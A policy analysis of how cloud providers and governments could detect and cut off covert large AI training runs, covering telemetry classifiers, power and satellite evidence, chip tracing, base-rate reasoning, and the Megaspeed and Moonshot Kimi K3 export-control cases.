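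Under British law, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. It must hold the transaction for up to seven working days while it waits for an answer. If the agency refuses, the bank must hold it for another 31 days, a period that courts can extend.

Banks can report on weak evidence because a report does little harm to an innocent customer, who usually never learns of it. Cloud providers have no comparable way to report a suspected training run. AWS has to notify a customer when it suspends their account, and Google will explain a suspension on request unless the law prohibits it. AWS also promises not to give customer content to a government without a legal obligation, and the US Stored Communications Act generally restricts the customer information, including account records, that cloud providers can volunteer to officials.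 A confidential system for reporting suspicious use of computing power would therefore probably need new legislation.

It would also need shorter deadlines. A bank's 30 days would use up almost a third of a 100-day training run, and the Commerce Department's proposed 15 days would use up 15%. Keeping an account open is also riskier than it is for a bank, because a developer can copy a finished model to another country and keep using it, while investigators can often trace or freeze money later.

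The bank rules achieved little until the government enforced them. Egan and Heim write that compliance with American reporting requirements was low from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. They also cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A scheme for computing power should cost far less, since it would cover a few providers and their largest customers.

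### Whether suppliers or governments should decide

Governments can find out things about a customer that a supplier cannot. They can intercept communications and question informants, whereas Microsoft learned from a newspaper what Unit 8200 was storing. Governments also have to follow procedures that give the customer some protection. A company under a temporary denial order can get a decision on its appeal in about three weeks, but an American company that disputes an AWS suspension must send a letter describing its claim and then go to binding arbitration.

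Suppliers may also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Heim and colleagues note that many leading AI developers run large cloud businesses or have partnerships with them, so a provider might have to decide whether to cut off a competitor. Other providers have an incentive not to investigate their customers. An operator in Southeast Asia that depends on Chinese tenants, for example, could lose much of its income by examining them too closely.

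A supplier can act sooner than the government and with more direct evidence. It can see a customer's usage rise on the day it happens, when officials may not know that the account exists. It can suspend the account within minutes and restore it if the customer provides a good explanation. Its contract also applies even if the developer is not Chinese and nothing has been exported. For a training run that could finish in ten weeks, these advantages may matter more than the government's better intelligence.

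A system could combine the two by letting the provider suspend an account for a few days on its own evidence and report the case in confidence. Officials would then have a fixed time to order a longer cut-off or let the customer resume. This system, which resembles the British pause on suspicious payments, would limit the damage from a false alarm and leave the lasting decision to someone the customer can appeal to.

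That protection would disappear if officials could ask the supplier to make the lasting decision for them. AWS can terminate an agreement immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so an official who lacks the evidence for a formal order could get an account closed just by asking. According to David Sacks, officials made an informal request to Anthropic in June 2026 before they sent their letter.

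## Evidence that a hidden training run is taking place

Before a cut-off, a supplier or an official may need to establish where the chips are, whether someone is training a model on them, who that is, and whether any of it breaks a rule. Most evidence helps answer only one or two of these questions. A satellite image can reveal a data center but not its tenants, and a company register that reveals a hidden parent company won't show what its chips are computing.

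### Billing and usage records

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the billing and usage records that cloud providers already keep as a form of monitoring that regulators could use today. From these records a provider can calculate the most that an account could have computed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centers, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on these, twice its speed on 16-bit numbers. For an account that used 4,000 H100s for two weeks, the upper limit is:

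4,000 chips × 1,209,600 seconds × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That account cannot have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, whatever the customer was doing. Billing records are therefore more useful for clearing a customer than for incriminating one. A customer with much higher usage might be training in secret, but it might also be serving a popular chatbot, simulating the climate, or training a model it has reported. The records also cover only one provider's machines and don't prove who is really using them.

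### Recognising training from measurements

A provider can use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell training from other work. The classifier can use measurements such as power draw, memory use and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95% for such classifiers when nobody was trying to disguise the work.

Three studies published since June 2026 give more detailed error rates. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including temperature and power, sampled once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models and tested their classifier on jobs it had not seen. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables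 of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether metering a whole facility's power supply could reveal a training run. In each step of training, the chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Because the chips in a large run are synchronised, the facility's total power rises and falls with them. Inference has no such regular cycle, since users' requests start and finish at different times. The researchers' program searches the power readings for a regular cycle and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

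| Study | Where the measurement is taken | Test data | Training caught | False alarms | Caught under the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1,404 real jobs | 98.9% | 3.06% | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip's power cables | 930 real recordings | 94–100% | Part of a 3% overall error rate | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | The facility's power supply | Simulated | At least 96% | 1% per five minutes | 87% within a day |

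In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since supplied one for a facility meter, but only from simulations. They had to build their own model of the power that inference draws and have not checked it against real measurements. If real inference is more regular than their model assumes, the true false-alarm rate will be higher. The test also requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so it cannot be run on ordinary electricity bills.

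A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms if the provider repeats the test. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% applies to each 30-second window. A customer that runs inference all day fills 2,880 such windows, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them. A provider therefore needs a rule for judging the whole day. Kimpson and colleagues built one that adds up the evidence from successive five-minute windows, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that contained no large training run.

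The studies also tested operators who try to disguise training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that training by a determined state would be hard to identify from measurements like power draw. The new results are more encouraging. The classifiers caught most disguises nearly every time, and the disguise that worked best against the facility meter nearly doubled the computing power needed in a small training test. But a determined developer may find one the researchers didn't try.

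Readings from inside the chip are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the machine. A provider can rely on them when it monitors a tenant, but an outside inspector who suspects the provider needs a separate meter or chips whose readings are protected from tampering.

A positive result from any of these tests is evidence of a training-like job, but it doesn't identify the developer, and the job may be lawful. Kimpson and colleagues list several other things that could set off their detector, including large batches of inference, scientific programs that repeat a similar cycle, and the chips' own power-management system.

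### Electricity records and satellite images

An electricity company can identify customers that draw a lot of power at a constant rate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well this would work for clusters of different sizes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. The paper cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners can have similar loads. A cluster of 100 chips draws about as much as a mid-size business with refrigeration, and the United States has millions of such businesses. Officials can use a large, constant load to decide where to look, but they need other evidence to determine what is using the power.

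Cooling equipment is the best clue on satellite images. A data center with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but may need cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to nine times that size have them. A data center with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. That figure is based on one small test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found all the data centers above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that a more thorough search, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites.

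At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a site at that limit, with 10,000 H100s, would pass the EU's threshold in 29 days and California's in more than nine months. A site that could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days would draw about 145 megawatts and would be much easier to detect.

Besides cooling, Epoch AI looks for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits for the generators can reveal the site's planned power capacity and sometimes its owner. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and it expects 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

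The first version of Epoch AI's data center database covered 13 large US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That figure is not the chance of finding a hidden site, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest projects and learns of many from company announcements and the news, which a covert developer would avoid. Even when Epoch AI has analysed a site in detail, it sometimes does not know who uses the chips.

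Spreading a run over many sites weakens several of these signals.

### Chip sales and customs records

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because so few companies make the chips. Public information already makes some of this tracking possible. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, so the number of physical chips differs.

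Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners that the data group together. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten believe further work could trace most of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for almost seven simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Accounting mistakes can also distort the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its "Other" owners category by about 1 million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). An unexplained gap of that size in these data could therefore be either a hidden stockpile or a calculation error.

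Epoch AI estimates each owner's share of chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and news of large purchases, without tracking individual chips. A chip maker may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips are running in a data center. The data also list chips by owner, so chips that a covert developer rents from Microsoft would count as Microsoft's.

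Customs records can show which countries AI chips go to. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A sudden rise in a small country's imports could point to smuggling, but also to a new data center or a busy server factory. The records also won't correctly identify chips that smugglers falsely describe.

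Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled, but this figure is highly uncertain. Public allegations up to the end of 2025 add up to almost 300,000, and courts have not yet ruled on most of them. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to assume what share of smuggling comes to light, and it used a range from 10% to 80%.

Sales records can be much stronger evidence about a single buyer. US prosecutors have charged Supermicro employees with sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed servers on to China. According to the indictment, this company could not store or use the quantities it was buying. If proven, this would be hard to explain innocently, but it would not show that anyone had trained a model on the servers.

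### End-use checks

An end-use check shows which chips are at a site on one day. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could also leave cameras behind to check that the chips stay there. Governments could start doing this immediately, without new technology, if operators let the inspectors in.

If inspectors find fewer chips than a company imported, they have reason to ask where the rest are. Nvidia, for example, found equipment equivalent to some 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, but Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. The missing chips may be in China, but they may also be in a warehouse, under repair or at a site the inspectors did not visit. The operator should be able to account for them by producing the chips or the records of their sale.

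A passed inspection is weaker evidence against smuggling than it seems. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes an order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled. Inspectors who find every chip in place cannot tell whether the chips are moved later unless they leave cameras or return.

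### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Employees may know who the real customer is, what the model is for and whether managers meant to break the law, none of which a meter can measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence among six largely independent ways to check compliance. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation compared with new hardware. They work less well when few people know the secret, as at a small site, or when those people are loyal or good at lying to interviewers.

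An informant may have a grudge, want a reward or know only some of the facts. An engineer who knows that 3,000 chips are training a model may not know that the company's lawyers have already notified the European Commission. Investigators should therefore try to get evidence they can check, such as an invoice, an internal message or an account name.

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the operator's cooperation, but they can see only a limited amount from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heavy traffic between chips during training stays on the data center's internal network. Outsiders would see only modest, irregular traffic, such as data downloads. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be near the site, so agencies can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

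Intercepted messages between managers could be far more useful, since they might reveal the developer's identity and intentions. But other people can't easily check them. An agency may refuse to reveal how it got a message, so a supplier or a foreign government would have to trust the agency.

### The finished model

The release of a powerful model shows that somebody trained it, but the model's performance is only a rough guide to how much compute the training used. Given the average error in Epoch AI's estimates, a model that appears to have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train may have taken only 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

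A model's performance is even weaker evidence that its developer used forbidden chips. The developer may have found a more efficient training method, bought its chips before the controls began, rented chips lawfully or used Huawei's. It may also have trained the model on a stronger model's answers. This technique, called distillation, can raise performance at a much lower cost.

A developer that doesn't disclose its hardware is not suspicious for that reason alone. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of top models.

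Evidence from a finished model also comes too late to stop the training run that produced it, but it can justify a closer look at the developer's suppliers before the next run.

### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

When covert developers are rare, even a good test will flag mostly innocent customers. In an invented example, a cloud company has 1,000 large customers, 5 of them covert developers. A test catches 90% of the covert developers and wrongly flags 5% of the other customers. The table gives the average numbers in each group, for one test and for further tests that are equally good and fully independent.

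| Group | Covert developers | Other customers | Chance that a customer in the group is a covert developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by one test | 4.5 | 49.75 | 8% |
| Flagged by two tests | 4.05 | 2.49 | 62% |
| Flagged by three tests | 3.65 | 0.12 | 97% |

Before any test, the odds that a customer is a covert developer are 5 to 995. Each test flags 90% of covert developers and 5% of other customers, so each independent flag multiplies those odds by 18. One flag raises the chance that the customer is a covert developer to about 8%. If a second, independent test then clears the customer, the chance falls to about 1%.

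Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a flag much more than catching the last few covert developers. If the test caught every covert developer, a customer flagged once would have a 9% chance of being one, instead of 8%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent customers instead of 5%, that chance would rise to 31%. Requiring flags from two tests would miss about one covert developer in five.

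Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified a job as training, it was right 97% of the time, but 62% of the jobs in their collection were training. If only 5 in 1,000 customers were training models and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would be right about 14% of the time when it identified training.

Many customers train models openly and lawfully, and a training detector will flag them too. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, of whom 5 are covert developers and 199 train models lawfully. A perfect training detector would flag all 204, and only 2.5% of them would be covert developers. The provider can identify covert developers much more accurately if it also compares the detector's results with each customer's stated use. For example, training on an account opened for inference is a more useful signal than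 training alone.

### Signals that share a source

The jump from 8% to 62% depends on the two tests being independent, meaning that an innocent customer that sets off the first is no more likely than any other innocent customer to set off the second.

Two measurements of the same machines are usually not independent. If an innocent customer runs large batches of inference in a regular cycle that makes the chip readings look like training, a meter on the same servers will probably pick up the same cycle. If the second test wrongly flags half of the innocent customers that the first one flagged, instead of 5%, a customer flagged by both has a 14% chance of being guilty. If it flags exactly the same customers as the first, the chance stays at 8%.

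Reports can share a source too, so three newspaper articles that all rely on one indictment count as a single piece of evidence. When Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips, it didn't add the chips that journalists saw on sale in China to those that prosecutors say left Supermicro, because some may be the same chips. It treated the two totals as separate estimates of the same quantity.

Whether two signals are independent also depends on what they are used to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent, which is reasonable for finding a hidden data center, since a building can look ordinary and still draw an unusual amount of power. But the two are not independent evidence of a covert developer, because any honest data center has both large chillers and a large electricity bill.

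Pieces of evidence are most convincing together when they would be wrong for different reasons. A classifier can mistake batch inference for training, and a company register can be out of date, but the same innocent customer is unlikely to be affected by both errors. Investigators should still be careful about multiplying odds if the first signal influenced how they found the second. If they searched a flagged customer's records until something looked odd, that oddity is much weaker evidence than one found by a routine check of all customers.

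### What the file should contain

To support a suspicion, a file needs a dated record of what someone observed and how, the method's error rate if measured, what the customer said it would do, and a list of innocent explanations not yet checked. A single flag from a classifier supports only a suspicion. At odds like those in the example, it justifies preserving the records, questioning the customer and perhaps holding new shipments until the customer answers, but not closing the account in the middle of the customer's work.

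An Entity List decision requires evidence that meets the "reasonable cause" standard, so the file has to set out specific facts and the rule or national interest they concern. It should contain at least two pieces of evidence from different sources, at least one of which helps identify the developer. For example, usage records might show six weeks of training on an account opened for inference, and payment records might link the account to a parent company in Shenzhen. The file should include the customer's reply, if investigators could safely ask for one, and explain why the most likely innocent explanation does not fit the evidence. If some of the evidence is secret, officials should record what it adds and whether the other evidence would be enough without it.

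To prove a violation, investigators need evidence for each of its elements. In an export case, this means the chips' serial numbers and classification, documents or testimony identifying the real recipient or user, and confirmation that the required license does not exist. If the violation depends on what the supplier knew, investigators also need the supplier's messages and internal records. In a case under the EU AI Act, they need a calculation that puts the run above 10^25 FLOP by more than the margin of error, evidence that the developer placed the model on the EU market, and confirmation that the Commission received no notification. They should keep the original logs and a record of everyone who has handled them, so that the developer's expert can repeat the calculation.

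## Megaspeed and Moonshot: two suspicions and what was done

The US government began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024 on suspicion that it was passing Nvidia chips to China, but did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, had already unveiled its Kimi K3 model when the White House accused the company in July 2026 of using barred chips.

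### Megaspeed up to June 2025

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that an executive, Alice Huang, took a controlling stake that year. In 2024 Megaspeed committed to buy $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year.

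Megaspeed was a new company with Chinese origins that was placing enormous orders, and BIS later listed several of these features as red flags. The most important question was who owned it, because since November 2023 a supplier has needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The sales needed licenses if 7Road still controlled Megaspeed, but probably not if Alice Huang had really taken over and ran the company from Singapore. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

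The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The public didn't know about it, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), later testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. No order restricted Megaspeed's purchases at that stage.

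In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June a Commerce official and Singaporean police questioned Alice Huang about whether she had sent technology to China instead of Malaysia, its stated destination. The police were not satisfied with her answers and took her passport, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Officials also carried out an end-use check at a Megaspeed site that month, MeriTalk reports.

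In the same month, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the company's "no-sell list", an internal list of firms that Nvidia has decided not to do business with. Nvidia can add a firm without any particular evidence and remove it at any time. The list has no legal force, so a server maker that has already bought Nvidia's chips can lawfully sell them to a company on it. Nvidia did not disclose the block on Megaspeed until November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, so other suppliers could not have taken it as a public warning.

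### Deliveries after the no-sell listing

Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia's best chips. Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that it imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The New York Times counted more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware in records of shipments to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. The two totals probably include many of the same chips.

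If each GB300 has the same TPP as a B300, the November imports alone came to about 950 million TPP, 79 times the threshold that BIS set for rented computing power a year later.

Nvidia has given several accounts of its dealings with Megaspeed:

- In mid-November 2025, it said that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and that the answer was no.
- In about August 2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call.
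- In November 2026, a spokesman said that Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments in June 2025 and that the ban was still in place, although Commerce had since allowed it to send parts and replacement components.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Nvidia might have already decided on a cut-off itself and asked in 2025 only whether the law required one. But replacement parts could hardly account for 17,544 new chips. When the New York Times showed Nvidia some of the shipping records, the company did not explain why the deliveries had continued.

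Other companies may have made the deliveries. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips through hardware partners, and a partner could have filled its orders from stock or under an older contract. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners that was 50,000 too low. If that was an honest mistake, Nvidia did not know how many chips its partners were delivering to a customer under federal investigation. In that case, its no-sell list could stop its own sales without stopping partners from supplying its chips.

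Nvidia also had few people to check. About three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to The Business Times.

### Whether any chips went to China

Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had found nothing wrong on its site visits, and in mid-November that it had checked the inventory and everything was where it should be. In December it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

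Those gaps make Nvidia's assurances weak evidence that the chips stayed in place. The gaps are not good evidence of smuggling either, because Megaspeed had a profitable use for chips outside China. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, by Bloomberg's estimate from trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba. Reuters' higher figure of $13.3 billion, cited in International Business Times' *Reuters: Company Linked to Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026), is for contracts, which can include hardware that never arrived.

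Jensen Huang had long argued that AI servers were too big to smuggle, since a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 Blackwell servers into China. One defendant had messaged a driver to bring a forklift. The case weakens Huang's argument but adds no evidence against Megaspeed, whose chips were not involved.

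Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two days earlier he had told House lawmakers that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China".

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. The Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed by late November 2026. On December 3, KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) still described the company as under investigation.

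### Seventeen months from inspection to listing

BIS agents spent months on the case before the Justice Department took it over. In August 2025, Teter told them by email that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official in charge of chip controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, according to a New York Times report described in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026).

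The order of events doesn't prove that Teter's emails caused the pause. Prosecutors often want control of a case that may end in criminal charges. But a criminal investigation doesn't prevent the government from adding a company to the Entity List, because a listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that there is a significant risk, not proof of a crime.

Secrecy does not explain the delay well either. Investigators sometimes leave a suspect alone so that it won't destroy evidence or change its methods, but Megaspeed already knew about the investigation. Officials had questioned its head and visited one of its sites.

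The case became a national scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. US intelligence agencies believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Commerce then came under pressure to explain why it had still not added Megaspeed to the Entity List. On November 15, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the department had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had wanted the listing "for months, but Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

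Bessent's complaint doesn't fully match the written procedure, under which the other departments could have proposed the listing themselves and outvoted Commerce. But Commerce runs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it has several chances to slow the process. Officials have not said whether anyone made a formal proposal before November.

Commerce and Justice responded on November 17 with a joint statement that gave the dates of the investigation, credited Commerce's investigators and promised to enforce the law against any criminal conduct. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025 and had also held back listings of other companies to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

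BIS finally filed the listing on November 23, 2026, covering Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It cited "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had taken place, and it did not identify the chips it was concerned about or who might have received them.

The government could probably have made the same finding in the summer of 2025. It already had signs of suspicious trade, a company with Chinese origins, and an executive whose answers had not satisfied the police. Officials may have gathered stronger evidence later and kept it secret, but their published reason doesn't depend on it. Meanwhile, Megaspeed had received more than $800 million of hardware.

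Senator Pete Ricketts has proposed a bill that would force a decision on listing within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The Senate Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### What the listing stops

Suppliers now need a license to send any of the seven companies anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should deny the license. The requirement includes spare parts, which Commerce had let Nvidia send to Megaspeed. Shipments already on their way could continue if they arrived within 30 days.

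The November rule already required a license to send advanced chips to Megaspeed in all three countries, so the listing changed less for chips than it would have a week earlier. BIS might have granted a license under that rule, but the listing made a refusal very likely. It also extended the license requirement to ordinary equipment.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing had a serious gap because BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends an Entity List entry to more foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, so McGuire thought Megaspeed could still buy them. BIS rejected this. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under the EAR wherever they are made, but concludes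 that the gap may cover some slower foreign-made chips and networking equipment.

The listing does not disable the chips Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's trade ministry may have more influence over those, since it said it would advise data center operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies. If the operators follow that advice, Megaspeed will have to move its servers or leave them idle. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said investigations there were continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around US controls.

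One of the other listed companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. A Commerce official said all six had some link to Megaspeed. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues. BIS did not publish facts specific to Apex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a partner in suspected diversion or just a large customer.

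### Moonshot and Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of buying servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and of also using such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model (training K3 on Fable's answers) and of switching between access methods to avoid detection.

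By then K3 was finished. Reports give different release dates because Moonshot released the model in two stages. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled K3 in the week beginning July 13 and planned to publish the weights on July 27. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and taking away the developer's chips won't stop them.

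Kratsios published no evidence with his post, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) notes. His accusation about chips contains separate claims that need different proof. Purchase records could show that Moonshot acquired servers, and a Thai operator's account records could show that Moonshot used the operator's GB300s. Neither would show that it trained K3 on them, which Kratsios himself presents as an inference by writing "likely to train".

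The timing casts doubt on the claim about Fable. The Commerce Department's June directive took Fable 5 offline soon after its release, so Moonshot would have had only two to three weeks of public access before it unveiled K3. For a similar reason, some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers late in training or relied on older models. According to Hamit, Anthropic had earlier said that Moonshot used fake accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

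Moonshot also reportedly rented about 20,000 chips through Alibaba. Even if these were no faster than H100s, they could have passed 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. A developer with access to that many rented chips could train a large model without smuggling any.

Kratsios did not say what would happen to Moonshot. Bessent had said the day before that the government could sanction foreign companies that stole US technology, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He had also raised the possibility of using the Entity List. But when Commerce resumed its listings in November, Moonshot was not among the seven companies it named.

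Of the measures taken, the November 2026 rule on rented computing power most clearly affected Moonshot's supply. It took effect 120 days after the accusation, but gives existing hosts 90 days to get a license. It may have affected new arrangements faster. A deal involving Moonshot in Indonesia, one of the five countries that now need licenses for advanced chips, reportedly fell through within days. The timing suggests that the rule was the reason, but the deal could also have failed over price or financing.

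### What was illegal at the time

Some of the conduct in these cases would have been a crime or a civil violation when it happened. Some was restricted only later, and some was merely unwelcome to the US government.

| Alleged or reported conduct | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed sending advanced chips on to China | Illegal without a license |
| A supplier selling advanced chips to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was in China | Illegal without a license since November 17, 2023 |
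| A supplier selling to Megaspeed after June 2025 if it had no Chinese parent | Lawful, unless the supplier knew of a planned violation |
| Megaspeed renting chips in Malaysia to Alibaba | Lawful under BIS's earlier advice, though BIS now says some of the original exports needed licenses |
| Moonshot buying GB300 servers, in China or abroad | Illegal without a license |
| Moonshot renting GB300s in Thailand | The same as for Alibaba in Malaysia |
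| Moonshot distilling Fable | A breach of Anthropic's terms and possibly theft of trade secrets, but not a violation of the chip controls |

The evidence is mostly strongest for the conduct that is least clearly illegal. Trade records support the finding that Megaspeed imported chips after June 2025, and Bloomberg reported that it rented many of its chips to Alibaba. No one has published enough evidence to show that Megaspeed illegally diverted chips or has a hidden Chinese owner. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Moonshot's access to GB300s had broken US export rules, but that is doubtful for any chips Moonshot only rented in Thailand.

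The uncertainty also matters for suppliers. After Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony, Representative Brian Mast accused him of "a willful blindness to the crossroads of national security and his chips". Under the EAR, willfully avoiding the facts can count as knowledge of them. But Nvidia would be liable on that basis only if there was a violation, such as a delivery to a Chinese-owned company without a license, and breaking its own no-sell list does not count as one.

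A cut-off in either case would therefore have had to be based on risk. For Megaspeed, BIS could have sent is-informed letters to Nvidia and its server partners in June 2025, since these require only an unacceptable risk and can take effect within hours. Unlike Nvidia's private list, the letters would have bound the partners, and they might have stopped the shipments that began in October.

For Moonshot, the government would have had to act before mid-July 2026, based on whatever it knew then about the servers in Thailand. Cutting off Moonshot's chips after that could slow its next model but not undo K3.

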